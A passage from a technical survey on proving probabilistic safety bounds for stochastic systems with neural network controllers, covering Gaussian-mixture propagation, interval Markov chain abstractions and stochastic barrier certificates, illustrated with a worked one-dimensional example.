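The bounds are close in relative terms only when a collision is likely. Each bound also applies to a single step, and adding them over the ten steps gives a vacuous bound of 115% on the failure probability. This system has an easier solution, since it is linear with Gaussian noise and its exact distribution is a mixture of two Gaussians at every step.

A better route to the whole path uses the same error terms. The mixture is the exact distribution of a modified system, whose state jumps to the centre of its cell before $f$ acts. We can run the original and modified systems side by side and choose their noise so that their next states coincide as often as possible. While the two states agree, they separate at the next step with probability at most the total variation distance between the two Gaussians. The chance that they ever separate is therefore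 at most the sum in the recursion, and

$$P(\text{failure within } T) \le \hat P(\text{failure within } T) + \text{accumulated error}.$$

The program computes the first term on the right by removing the probability mass in the unsafe set after every step and counting it as failed.

In the running example at $T=10$, adding the marginal bounds gives about 0.98 and the deviation bound gives 0.42. This argument gives about 0.205, which is 0.0107 plus an accumulated error of 0.194. Using 1,200 cells of width 0.005 instead of 60 of width 0.1 reduces the accumulated error to about 0.01 and the bound to about 0.02.

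### Where a neural controller enters

None of the four benchmarks contains a neural network. The recursion is the same for a neural control loop, but the maximum of $f(x)-f(c_k)$ over a cell is harder to find. Bound propagation can give an upper bound on this maximum. A loose bound increases the error term, but the result remains valid.

However, crude bounds, such as those from interval arithmetic, would triple the error in most of the state space. In the cell from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, interval arithmetic puts the control between −0.3 and −0.25, and so the next state before noise between 0.2 and 0.35. The centre goes to 0.275, so the distance is up to 0.075 and the error is 0.060. With linear bounds, the program finds that neither neuron changes sign and that $f(x) = 0.5x$ throughout the cell, so the distance is exactly 0.025 and the error is 0.020.

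Smaller cells also tighten the network's bounds, as in deterministic verification, but the number of cells is the main computational burden. The program has to run bound propagation for every new cell, and for a drone with a twelve-dimensional state, halving every side of one cell creates $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ new cells.

### Measuring the error as a distance

The total variation recursion carries old errors over in full, even if the controller pulls all states towards the target. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, criticise the earlier bounds for growing linearly with time whatever $f$ is. The Wasserstein distance avoids this when the closed loop is contracting, because it measures how far probability has to move, and contraction shortens that distance.

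For $\rho \ge 1$, the $\rho$-Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$ is

$$W_\rho(P,Q) = \Big(\inf \mathbb{E}\,\|X - Y\|^\rho\Big)^{1/\rho},$$

where the infimum runs over all ways of drawing $X$ from $P$ and $Y$ from $Q$ together. The experiments all use $\rho = 2$, which makes it a root-mean-square distance.

*Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) computes a Gaussian mixture and a radius $\theta_t$ at each step, such that the true distribution lies within $\theta_t$ of the mixture. The method builds the mixture much as before. *Quantisation* moves each state to the nearest of a finite set of points, $f$ maps those points forward, and adding the noise turns each one into a Gaussian.

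The radius follows from tracking two states, one drawn from the true distribution and one from the mixture, at a root-mean-square distance of at most $\theta_t$. Quantisation moves the second state by a root-mean-square distance $\theta_\Delta$, so the distance is now at most $\theta_t + \theta_\Delta$. Applying $f$ multiplies it by at most the Lipschitz constant $L$. Adding the same noise to both states leaves it unchanged. If the noise distribution is itself known only up to a Wasserstein distance $\theta_w$, that distance comes on top:

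$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_w + L\,(\theta_t + \theta_\Delta).$$

For $L < 1$ and a quantisation error of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the radius settles at or below

$$\frac{\theta_w}{1-L} + \frac{L}{1-L}\,\varepsilon,$$

so the approximation can remain useful over an unlimited horizon. With cells of width 0.1 the quantisation error is $0.1/\sqrt{12} = 0.029$. If the controller in the running example halved the state everywhere, the radius would never exceed 0.029. The actual controller saturates, which makes $L = 1$, and the radius grows by 0.029 per step to about 0.25 at time 10.

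The actual theorem is more flexible than a single Lipschitz constant. For each point $c_k$ it requires numbers $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ that limit how far $f$ can separate $c_k$ from any other state. If a state $x$ lies at distance $s$ from $c_k$, and $f(x)$ lies at distance $s'$ from $f(c_k)$, then the two distances must satisfy

$$(s')^\rho \le \beta_k + \alpha_k s^\rho.$$

The new radius is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_w + \Big(\max_k \alpha_k\,(\theta_t+\theta_\Delta)^\rho + \sum_k \omega_k \beta_k\Big)^{1/\rho}.$$

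A steep region raises the maximum $\alpha_k$, which applies to the whole system, whereas $\beta_k$ adds to the error bound in proportion to its cell's probability. If $f$ is steep only where the state seldom goes, it is therefore better to use $\beta_k$ there. Bound propagation computes both constants, but they must be valid for all $x$, not just those in the cell, because the true distribution may put probability elsewhere. For a neural network, this is much harder than bounding the maximum over a small cell.

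### Choosing and merging the points

The quantisation method comes from work on networks with random weights. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) approximates each layer's output in turn with a Gaussian mixture, and the later papers do the same for each time step.

Finding the best set of points for a Gaussian in several dimensions is intractable in general, but the best points in one dimension are easy to compute. *discretize_distributions* (Adams, Alwash and Laurenti, 2025) describes software that rotates the axes so that the Gaussian's coordinates are independent, then builds a grid from the best one-dimensional points along each new axis. The squared error is the sum of the one-dimensional squared errors, each multiplied by the variance along its axis.

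For variances of 4 and 1, for example, six points can form a 3 × 2 grid or a line of six along the longer axis. With the best one-dimensional points, the mean squared error is $4 \times 0.190 + 0.363 = 1.12$ for the grid and $4 \times 0.058 + 1 = 1.23$ for the line, so the grid is better. The software looks up the possible layouts and the best one-dimensional points in tables, computes each layout's error from the variances, and picks the layout with the smallest error. When several Gaussians in a mixture overlap around one peak and share axes, the software gives them a joint grid to avoid placing nearly identical points.

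Adams and colleagues can also *compress* the result. After $f$ has moved the points, they use clustering to merge them into a smaller number $N$. They then use a linear program to compute the Wasserstein distance between the old and new sets of points, and include this distance in the radius.

The printed algorithm seems to add the compression error at the wrong step. It adds the error to $\theta_t$ before multiplying by the factor for $f$, but compression happens after $f$, so the triangle inequality requires adding it after the multiplication. The printed order makes the radius too small for contracting systems, and if the code follows it, their published radii are slightly optimistic.

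### From a radius to an event probability

Converting a Wasserstein radius into a bound on the probability of failure requires a margin around the unsafe set. Two distributions can be very close in Wasserstein distance even if one lies just outside the unsafe set, with failure probability 0, and the other lies just inside it, with failure probability 1.

Suppose $W_\rho(P, \hat P) \le \theta$, and draw $X$ from $P$ and $Y$ from $\hat P$ together so that $\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^\rho \le \theta^\rho$. If $X$ is in the unsafe set $U$, then either $Y$ is within distance $r$ of $U$ or the two states are more than $r$ apart. Markov's inequality limits the probability of the second case: a non-negative quantity with mean $\mu$ exceeds $\tau$ with probability at most $\mu/\tau$. Writing $U_r$ for the unsafe set enlarged by $r$, we get

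$$P(X \in U) \le \hat P(U_r) + \Big(\frac{\theta}{r}\Big)^{\rho}$$

for every $r > 0$. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains, some distribution attains Markov's bound whenever $\mu \le \tau$, so the mean alone cannot give a better one.

At time 2 of the running example, cells of width 0.1 give a radius of 0.0154. (The local slopes of $f$ suffice here because the distribution at time 1 is known exactly.) With $r = 0.3$, the enlarged unsafe set is $|x| \ge 1.7$, which has probability 0.0030 under the mixture. Adding the other term, $(0.0154/0.3)^2 = 0.0026$, gives a bound of 0.0056. The true probability is 0.00055, and the total variation bound from the same cells is 0.021.

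A larger margin reduces the error term but includes more of the mixture, so the user has to search for the best $r$. For a fixed margin and $\rho = 2$, halving the cell size divides the error term by four but only halves the total variation error. The formula is also slightly loose. The worst distribution within the radius is found by moving the mass nearest to the unsafe set first, and calculating its effect directly lowers the bound from 0.0056 to about 0.004.

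This is again a marginal bound. Unlike the total variation argument, it doesn't extend to the whole path with the same error, because two nearby states can lie on opposite sides of the boundary at any step.

### Radii after twenty steps

Adams and colleagues tested several systems, including a piecewise-linear "double spiral", a model of four connected water tanks and a pendulum. The pendulum model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons, trained to imitate the dynamics. The same mathematics applies to any network that serves as $f$, although this one is not a controller. The table shows the radius after 20 steps for small uncertainty in the initial and noise distributions.

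| Quantisation points | Points after compression | Water tanks | Double spiral | Neural pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.524 | 0.115 | 0.554 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.393 | 0.099 | 0.423 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.325 | 0.093 | 0.355 |

Using a hundred times as many quantisation points and ten times as many compressed points reduces the pendulum's radius by only about a third, to 0.355. This is still large compared with the noise, whose standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.022 in the two coordinates. Making the error term $(\theta/r)^2$ equal to 0.01 would require enlarging the unsafe set by 3.55, which is more than half a turn if the angle is in radians. Adams and colleagues use the radius for an easier task, locating the mean of the true distribution.

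When the noise distribution is uncertain by 0.1, the pendulum's radius rises above 2.4. This uncertainty is about four times the size of the noise itself, so a large radius is expected. Adams and colleagues attribute the rise to exponential accumulation, but in their results the growth is almost linear. Raising $\theta_w$ from 0.001 to 0.1 raises the final radius by 2.065, which is 20.9 times the increase in $\theta_w$. Over twenty steps, this implies a growth factor of only about 1.004 per step. The slack in the network's bounds has therefore turned a possibly stable system into one where errors neither fade nor grow much.

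The double spiral behaves as the fixed-point formula predicts. It contracts by a factor of 0.8 within each linear region, so uncertainty in the noise should be multiplied by $1 + 0.8 + \dots + 0.8^{19} = 4.94$ over twenty steps. In the experiment, raising $\theta_w$ from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the radius by 0.445, which is 4.94 times the increase in $\theta_w$.

### Noise that is not simply added

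A gust may act on a drone through its speed or orientation, so the next state is $f(x(t), w(t))$ rather than $f(x(t)) + w(t)$. Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) handle this case by quantising the state and the noise together. They apply $f$ to each pair of state and noise values, which gives a finite set of weighted points instead of a Gaussian mixture. Total variation would be useless for measuring the error, since the total variation distance between a finite set of points and a continuous distribution is always 1. The method needs a grid over both state and noise, which limits it to fewer dimensions.

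The paper also shows how much the choice of $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ affects the bound. The program starts with every $\beta_k = 0$, then replaces the largest $\alpha_k by a constant $\beta_k$ as long as this lowers the bound. The next table compares the resulting radii at step 50 with those from a global Lipschitz constant and with a simulation-based estimate of the true distance.

| System | Lipschitz constant only | Chosen $\alpha_k$, $\beta_k$ | Estimated true distance |
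|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional network layer | 0.356 | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| Mountain car | $1.1\times10^{14}$ | 3.18 | 0.068 |
| Water tanks | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.077 |

The mountain car, a standard control problem about driving out of a valley, shows the largest gain, but its bound of 3.18 is still uninformative. The model clamps both coordinates of the next state (before noise) to an interval of length 1.7, so two such states are at most about 2.4 apart. The bound for the network layer is more encouraging because it levels off after about ten steps, at sixteen times the estimated distance.

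### Mixtures inside a predictive controller

A controller can also use the mixture to choose its inputs. In *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation*, Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri (2026) predict the next ten or fifteen states as mixtures and optimise the inputs so that each prediction satisfies the constraints with high probability. The probability that a mixture satisfies a linear constraint $a^\top x \le b$ is a weighted sum of normal cumulative distribution functions, which a standard optimiser can handle.

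Their conversion from a Wasserstein radius $\theta$ to a probability needs no margin. The noise limits how concentrated the mixture can be, so only so much probability can lie near the boundary, and

$$\big|P(a^\top x \le b) - \hat P(a^\top x \le b)\big| \le \sqrt{\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\|a\|}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a}}\;\theta}.$$

The formula is convenient but very loose for rare events. In the running example, it allows an error of 0.16 for $x(2) \ge 2$, an event with probability of only 0.0003. It is loose because it assumes the worst possible concentration of probability at the boundary, while the margin formula uses the mixture's actual mass there.

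The experiments use only three quantisation points. In a two-dimensional problem with Gaussian noise and two obstacles, the controller broke no constraint in 20 runs. Its average cost was 29.6, compared with 46.6 for a controller that predicts a single Gaussian, because it did not need a long detour. In a planar robot problem with two-peaked noise, its cost was again lower (86.8 against 92.0), but it broke the constraint in some runs, while the single-Gaussian controller never did.

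Prattis and colleagues attribute these violations to the small number of points and to the limits of their theorem, which covers a planned sequence of inputs, while the real controller replans after every step. To guarantee the robot's 99% constraint at a single step, their formula requires a Wasserstein error below $4 \times 10^{-6}$. The quantisation error in the experiment is at least 0.03, because three points always lie in a plane and so capture none of the noise perpendicular to it in the three-dimensional state space.

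## Interval Markov chain abstractions

The Gaussian-mixture method moves all the probability in a cell to the cell's centre and must account for the resulting error at every step. Another approach instead bounds how much the transition probabilities vary across the cell. This produces an *interval Markov chain*, a finite-state chain that has an interval instead of a single number for each transition probability. If there is a choice of actions at each step, the model is an *interval Markov decision process*.

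In the running example, cells of width 0.1 give a bound of about 0.016 on the ten-step failure probability, whose true value is about 0.0107. The mixture method gave a bound of 0.205 with the same cell width.

### From cells to intervals

The construction starts by dividing the safe set into boxes. For each cell $q$, bound propagation encloses the image $f(q)$ in a box $M$. If the state is anywhere in $q$, the next state is Gaussian with its mean somewhere in $M$, so the probability of landing in another cell $q'$ lies between

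$$\min_{m \in M} P(m + w \in q') \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{m \in M} P(m + w \in q').$$

When the noise coordinates are independent, both extremes are easy to find. For $q' = [a_1,b_1]\times\dots\times[a_n,b_n]$ the probability is a product,

$$P(m+w \in q') = \prod_l \left[\Phi\!\Big(\frac{b_l - m_l}{\sigma_l}\Big) - \Phi\!\Big(\frac{a_l - m_l}{\sigma_l}\Big)\right],$$

and each factor depends on one coordinate of the mean. The factor is largest when $m_l$ is at the midpoint of $[a_l, b_l]$ and falls as $m_l$ moves away in either direction. The maximum is therefore at the point of $M$ closest to the centre of $q'$, and the minimum is at the corner farthest from it. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, prove this and use it to fill in the whole chain with function evaluations instead of an optimisation for every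 pair of cells. If the noise is correlated, they first rotate and rescale the coordinates to make it independent, and lay the grid in the new coordinates.

Everything outside the partition becomes one extra state, $q_u$, which counts as unsafe. If the safe set is a box, the probability of entering $q_u$ is 1 minus the probability of landing in that box, and the same formula bounds it. (The definition in the 2022 paper subtracts the probability of $q_u$, which must be a mistake.) The state $q_u$ is *absorbing*, meaning the chain never leaves it, so a path that fails at any step still counts as failed at the end, and the result covers the whole horizon.

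No truncation is necessary, because the formula integrates the Gaussian tails exactly and assigns them to $q_u$. When the safe set is unbounded, as for a drone with a wall on only one side, a finite grid cannot cover it, and the chain treats safe states beyond the grid's edge as failures.

### Two cells of the example

In the cell $[0, 0.1]$, the loop halves the state, so the mean of the next state lies in $[0, 0.05]$. The probability of landing in the unsafe set is $6.3\times10^{-5}$ if the mean is 0 and $6.9\times10^{-5}$ if it is 0.05. The probability of staying in $[0, 0.1]$ is between 0.0793 and 0.0797.

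From $[1.9, 2]$, the saturated controller brings the mean into $[1.4, 1.5]$. The unsafe probability is then between 0.115 and 0.159, a much wider interval. The probability of landing in $[0.9, 1]$ is between 0.044 and 0.053.

These intervals rely on linear bounds for the network, which happen to be exact in both cells. For states in $[1.9, 2]$, plain interval arithmetic only places the control between −0.55 and −0.45, instead of at exactly −0.5. The mean then ranges over $[1.35, 1.55]$, and the interval for the unsafe probability widens to $[0.097, 0.184]$.

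### Interval value iteration

To bound the failure probability, we imagine an adversary who picks the transition probabilities at every step. They must lie in their intervals and add up to 1. Let $U_k(q)$ be the greatest failure probability that the adversary can achieve from cell $q$ at time $k$. It is always 1 in $q_u$, and at the end of the horizon it is 0 in every safe cell. Before that,

$$U_k(q) = \max_{\gamma} \sum_{q'} \gamma(q')\, U_{k+1}(q'),$$

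where $\gamma$ ranges over the allowed distributions.

The adversary can find the best distribution greedily. It gives every successor its lower bound, then raises each to its upper bound, in descending order of value, until the remaining probability runs out. No other allowed distribution does better, because any change can only move probability to successors of equal or lower value.

We illustrate the procedure with a coarse partition. Suppose two steps remain and the state is in $[1.9, 2]$. We group the successors into the unsafe set, the outer region $1 \le |x| < 2$, and the inner region $|x| < 1$. The probability of reaching the negative side of the outer region is negligible. Each group's value is an upper bound on the probability of failing in the last step.

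| Successor | Value | Allowed interval | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1 | 0.1151 to 0.1587 | 0.1587 |
| Outer | 0.1587 | 0.6731 to 0.6827 | 0.6827 |
| Inner | 0.0013 | 0.1587 to 0.2119 | 0.1587 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.947, which leaves 0.053 to distribute. Raising the unsafe probability to its upper bound uses 0.044, and the remaining 0.009 goes to the outer region. The bound is then $0.1587 + 0.6827 \times 0.1587 + 0.1587 \times 0.0013 = 0.267$. Using cells of width 0.1 lowers it to 0.19, mainly because the calculation no longer treats every state in the outer region as if it were at the boundary.

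The greedy rule also avoids a search over the corners of the polytope of allowed distributions, which can be very numerous. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with $2k+1$ successors and $(2k+1)\binom{2k}{k}$ corners, which is more than five trillion corners for 41 successors. The paper's algorithms compute the adversary's best response separately at each state and action. On models of drone and shuttle control without neural networks, they solved chains with up to 7,200 states and others with up to 14.9 million transitions.

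### Why the bounds enclose the true probability

Write $V_k(x)$ for the exact failure probability from state $x$ at time $k$, as in the first section. The claim is that $V_k(x) \le U_k(q)$ for every $x$ in $q$. At time $T$ the two are equal. If the claim holds at time $k+1$, then for every $x$ in a safe cell $q$,

$$V_k(x) = \sum_{q'} \int_{q'} V_{k+1}(y)\, p(y \mid x)\, dy \;\le\; \sum_{q'} P(q' \mid x)\, U_{k+1}(q') \;\le\; U_k(q).$$

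The first inequality replaces the exact value at each point of $q'$ by the upper bound for the cell. The second holds because the true probabilities $P(q' \mid x)$ lie in their intervals and add up to 1, so the adversary could have chosen them. If the order of the successors is reversed, the adversary minimises instead, and the same argument proves a lower bound.

The adversary may choose different transition probabilities at each visit to the same cell. The proof relies on this because the real state can be in a different part of the cell each time. Fixing one probability per transition, such as the probability from the cell's centre, would produce an ordinary Markov chain, which gives an estimate instead of a bound.

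For the cell $[0, 0.1]$, which contains the starting state, the two-step lower and upper bounds are 0.00046 and 0.00082. The next table compares the upper bound from 40 cells of width 0.1 with the deviation bound from the section on truncation.

| Horizon | Deviation bound, $L=0.75$ | Interval chain, 40 cells | Failure probability (numerical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.00007 | 0.00006 |
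| 2 | 0.013 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.0041 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.016 | 0.0107 |

At ten steps the interval chain's bound is about 50% too high, and halving the cell width should cut the excess roughly in half. The mixture method does worse on the same grid because its error is absolute. For example, Gaussians with means 0 and 0.05 have a total variation distance of 0.04, and the mixture bound includes an error of this kind at every step. The interval chain instead uses the difference between their probabilities of landing in the unsafe set, which is only 0.000005, so it has a large advantage when failures are rare.

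### Early work with neural networks

The first interval Markov chain abstractions of neural control loops were limited to certain kinds of plant, noise or controller. In *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) treated linear plants with Gaussian noise. They used a solver that handles the on–off pattern of every neuron exactly, rather than enclosing the image of each cell. For two cells and a threshold $p$, the solver checks whether some state in the first cell could reach the second with probability at least $p$, and a binary search over $p$ finds an upper bound on the transition probability. Since the cells are general polytopes, they bound the probability of landing in a cell by the smallest probability of landing in any one of the half-spaces that define it.

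They computed no lower bounds on the transition probabilities, so their adversary starts every successor at zero and fills them in order from most to least dangerous. They tested the method on a simulated robot moving in two dimensions, with laser distance sensors and a 32-neuron controller. The bounds stayed above the failure rate in about 10,000 simulated runs, but the gap widened as the horizon grew. They state their target as the probability of being unsafe after exactly $k$ steps, which is a marginal probability.

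In 2022, Adams and colleagues allowed nonlinear dynamics. They model the system, possibly in closed loop with a neural controller, as a neural network, and each action selects one of several such networks. They sought the best switching strategy for tasks such as reaching a target while avoiding an obstacle. With a single action, the same construction can be used to verify a fixed controller.

| State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Final number of cells | Time |
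|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 20 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| 3 | 4 × 50 | 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| 5 | 5 × 100 | 15,000 | 2 hours |

In the five-dimensional case, Adams and colleagues report that from a large part of the domain the task succeeds either almost always or almost never. (The near-certain successes cannot be right if the noise variance is 0.05, as listed. Three of the coordinates must stay within ±0.4, and a single step would break that limit with probability at least 0.2. The 0.05 may be a standard deviation.)

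Other early work, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020), considered discrete randomness, in which the controller's chosen action is accidentally executed twice with probability 0.2. Because the probabilities are known exactly, an ordinary Markov decision process suffices, and its choices represent uncertainty about where the state lies within a cell. Over seven steps, the abstraction had up to about 225,000 states for a pendulum and 75,000 for a pole balanced on a cart, and the runs took roughly 50 and 30 minutes, respectively.

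*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) analyzes controllers that choose actions at random using probabilities output by a neural network. These probabilities vary within a cell, so the abstraction must represent them as intervals. For an adaptive cruise controller over seven steps, the upper bound on the failure probability ranged from 0.62 to 0.031 depending on the shape and fineness of the cells. Computing the lowest bound took two and a half hours, compared with 29 minutes for the highest. Because the bound depends so heavily on the choice of cells, a high value is weak evidence that the controller is dangerous.

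That paper's printed formula for the upper bound on an action's probability needs correcting. The bound should combine the greatest score for that action with the least scores for the others. The formula instead uses 1 minus the least scores, which can make the bound too low when those scores are negative.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2023) studies aircraft collision-avoidance networks with a given stochastic model of the aircraft's motion. It uses network verification tools to overapproximate the controller's choices, then adapts the model-checking calculation so that its guarantees hold for the overapproximated controller. The method can handle a network that switches abruptly between a few advisories, for which an interval on a continuous control input would be of little use.

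### Refining the partition

A uniform grid wastes cells where the failure probability is clearly near 0 or 1. Adams and colleagues start from a coarse grid and repeatedly split the cells with the highest score. The score multiplies the gap between a cell's upper and lower values by the total width of the transition probability intervals into it, so a cell scores high when its value and the probability of moving into it are both uncertain. They split each cell along the direction that the network's linear bounds stretch most. For the three-dimensional car, this needed a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid at the finest resolution.

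Sun and colleagues refine a cell by looking for the state that has the worst transition probability. They cut the cell so that this state and its neighbours are in one part, which gives the other part a lower bound.

Vinzent and colleagues use counterexamples to refine their abstraction. Each cell is a set of states that agree on a list of linear conditions, or *predicates*. The list starts with only the condition that defines the unsafe set. If the abstraction allows too high a failure probability, the program collects abstract paths whose combined probability exceeds the limit. It then checks whether the real system, under the real network, can follow all of them from the same starting state. If not, it adds predicates that separate the states it had wrongly grouped.

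This procedure finished on 16 of 32 benchmark instances within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In ten of the 16, it showed that the network fails with probability at least 0.95, which is easier to establish than safety. The more informative results include an interval of 0.17 to 0.19 for a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, computed in about two hours. General-purpose probabilistic model checkers, with the network encoded in their input language, solved only one instance. The method does not apply to the running example because its state is not an integer.

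### The cost of dimension

The running example has 40 cells. The same resolution in all twelve coordinates of a drone would require $40^{12}$ cells, or about $1.7\times10^{19}$. The five-dimensional experiment uses 15,000 cells, which corresponds to fewer than seven per axis. Even this grid can have 675 million transition intervals with three actions.

Cells also have to be small compared with the noise. If the image of a cell is several standard deviations wide, the Gaussian may be centred on a target cell or far from it, so the interval for that transition probability runs from nearly 0 to nearly its maximum. Weaker noise makes a system safer, but the abstraction then needs smaller cells and therefore more computation.

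One way to reduce storage is to factor the transition probabilities. With independent noise and box-shaped cells, every transition probability is a product of one factor per coordinate, so a program can store intervals for the factors instead of the products. In two dimensions with 40 cells per axis, that means 80 intervals per source cell instead of 1,600, and the saving grows with the dimension.

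Value iteration on this *structured* abstraction processes one coordinate at a time. The adversary first chooses the distribution of the last coordinate for each outcome of the others, then that of the coordinate before it, and so on. The bound stays sound because the true distribution, which uses the same factors regardless of the other coordinates' values, is still an allowed choice. The bound is also at least as tight as the one from the product intervals, since every distribution the adversary can construct satisfies those intervals too. However, the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

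### Intervals that ignore each other

The adversary can choose a combination of probabilities that no real state produces. From $[0, 0.1]$, the upper bounds are computed with a mean of 0.05 for cells far to the right and a mean of 0 for cells far to the left, and the adversary uses both at once. In the two-step calculation this gives 0.00082, whereas using a single mean would give at most 0.00076. The difference is modest here, but it recurs at every step and grows with the width of the cells.

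Sun and colleagues already had a partial remedy in 2021. If two target cells are far apart, no single state can have a high probability of reaching both. The probability of reaching either is then close to the larger of the two upper bounds, and their program uses this instead of the sum.

In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) divide the noise into pieces with known probabilities and compute which cells the next state can reach under each piece. In their example, one piece has probability 0.2 and always leads to one of two cells. Separate intervals allow both cells to have probability zero, because the piece is not certain to lead to either one in particular. An interval for their combined probability would rule this out, and the paper's first model adds such intervals for many overlapping groups of cells. This model is tighter than one with only separate intervals, but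 it requires solving a linear program at every update.

Their second model, a *set-valued* Markov decision process, keeps the probability of each noise piece fixed and lets the adversary choose only the cell within the reachable group. For an upper bound on failure with a fixed controller, the update becomes

$$U_k(q) = \sum_c P(w \in c)\, \max_{q' \in R(q,c)} U_{k+1}(q'),$$

where $c$ runs over the noise pieces and $R(q,c)$ is the group of cells reachable from $q$ under $c$. This requires no linear program. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and noise pieces, it is at least as tight as any choice of groups in the first model.

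The table shows the average gap between the upper and lower probabilities of completing a task safely, and the time taken to compute these probabilities and, where necessary, find a controller.

| System | Cells | Gap, separate intervals | Gap, set-valued | Minutes, separate intervals | Minutes, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 2 variables | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 16.9 | 4.5 |
| Unicycle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 6.8 | 24.4 |
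| Temperature in 4 rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.1 | 6.8 |

None of these systems contains a neural network, although the method needs only an enclosure of the reachable set, which bound propagation can supply. Gracia and Lahijanian also compare their method only with intervals computed from the same noise pieces, which are looser than intervals from the Gaussian formula. With pieces of width 0.1, the greatest unsafe probability from $[0, 0.1]$ in the running example is 0.000104, compared with 0.000069 from the formula. A set-valued model has the same initial looseness and must offset it by excluding impossible combinations. For additive Gaussian noise and a low failure probability, it could therefore be worse than ordinary intervals unless the noise pieces are fine. It is most useful when noise enters nonlinearly, because the product formula does not apply there.

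## Stochastic barrier certificates

An interval Markov chain needs a separate failure bound for every cell at every time step. A *stochastic barrier certificate* replaces these bounds with one function $B$ that assigns each state a danger score. If the score is low at the start, high throughout the unsafe set, and rises slowly on average, the system is unlikely to reach the unsafe set soon. Checking these conditions requires only one step of the dynamics from each safe state, without computing the distribution of $x(t)$.

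### The conditions and the bound

The function $B$ has to satisfy four conditions for some numbers $\eta, \beta \ge 0$:

$$\begin{aligned}
B(x) &\ge 0 && \text{for every } x,\\
B(x) &\ge 1 && \text{for every unsafe } x,\\
B(x) &\le \eta && \text{for every initial } x,\\
\mathbb{E}[B(f(x)+w)] &\le B(x)+\beta && \text{for every safe } x.
\end{aligned}$$

Then

$$P(\text{failure within } T) \le \eta + \beta T.$$

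To prove it, freeze each path at the moment it enters the unsafe set and follow the quantity

$$M_t = B(x(t)) + \beta(T-t).$$

In one step, the first term rises by at most $\beta$ on average and the second falls by $\beta$. The expected next value of $M$ is therefore at most its current value, so $M$ is a *supermartingale*. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale reaches 1 with probability at most its starting value. A path that fails by time $T$ has $M_t \ge 1$ when it fails, and $M_0$ is at most $\eta + \beta T$, so the probability of failure by time $T$ is at most $\eta + \beta T$.

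The bound covers the whole horizon, with no union bound over time steps. It also holds from every initial state at once.

This argument does not truncate the noise. The Gaussian tails enter through the expectation, which has a closed form when $B$ is a polynomial. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, use the moments of the normal distribution to compute it, where $\mathbb{E}[w^n]$ is zero for odd $n$ and $1\cdot3\cdots(n-1)\,\sigma^n$ for even $n$.

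### Two barriers for the running example

The simplest candidate is $B(x) = x^2/4$, which equals 1 at $|x| = 2$ and 0 at the start, so $\eta = 0$. The noise has variance 0.25 and adds 0.0625 to the expected score wherever the state is:

$$\mathbb{E}[B(f(x)+w)] - B(x) = \frac{f(x)^2 - x^2}{4} + 0.0625.$$

The controller never moves the state away from the target, so the first term is at most zero, and it equals zero at $x=0$. This gives $\beta = 0.0625$, so the failure probability over ten steps is at most 0.625, compared with a true value of about 0.0107.

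Now take $B(x) = \cosh(4x)/\cosh(8)$. It also equals 1 at the boundary, and $\eta = 1/\cosh(8) = 0.0007$. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, $\mathbb{E}\cosh(4(m+w)) = e^2\cosh(4m)$, so the expected change is

$$\frac{e^2\cosh(4f(x)) - \cosh(4x)}{\cosh(8)}.$$

Where the loop halves the state, this is largest at $|x| \approx 0.61$, where it equals $(e^4/8+1)/\cosh(8) = 0.00525$. It is below 0.0004 where the controller saturates, so the ten-step bound is $0.0007 + 10 \times 0.00525 = 0.053$.

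### Why the shape matters

The bound charges the worst expected increase, $\beta$, at every step, wherever the state is. An expected decrease somewhere else earns no credit.

| State | $x^2/4$ | Expected change | $\cosh(4x)/\cosh(8)$ | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.0625 | 0.0007 | +0.0043 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | +0.0156 | 0.0025 | +0.0051 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.018 | +0.0003 |
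| 1.5 | 0.5625 | −0.25 | 0.135 | +0.00004 |

The quadratic barrier assigns state 1 a quarter of the value it assigns to failure, which is far too pessimistic. Ordinary noise near the target then adds too much to the bound on failure probability, and the large expected decreases farther out do not tighten it. The cosh barrier stays almost flat near the target and rises steeply near the boundary, where the risk is concentrated.

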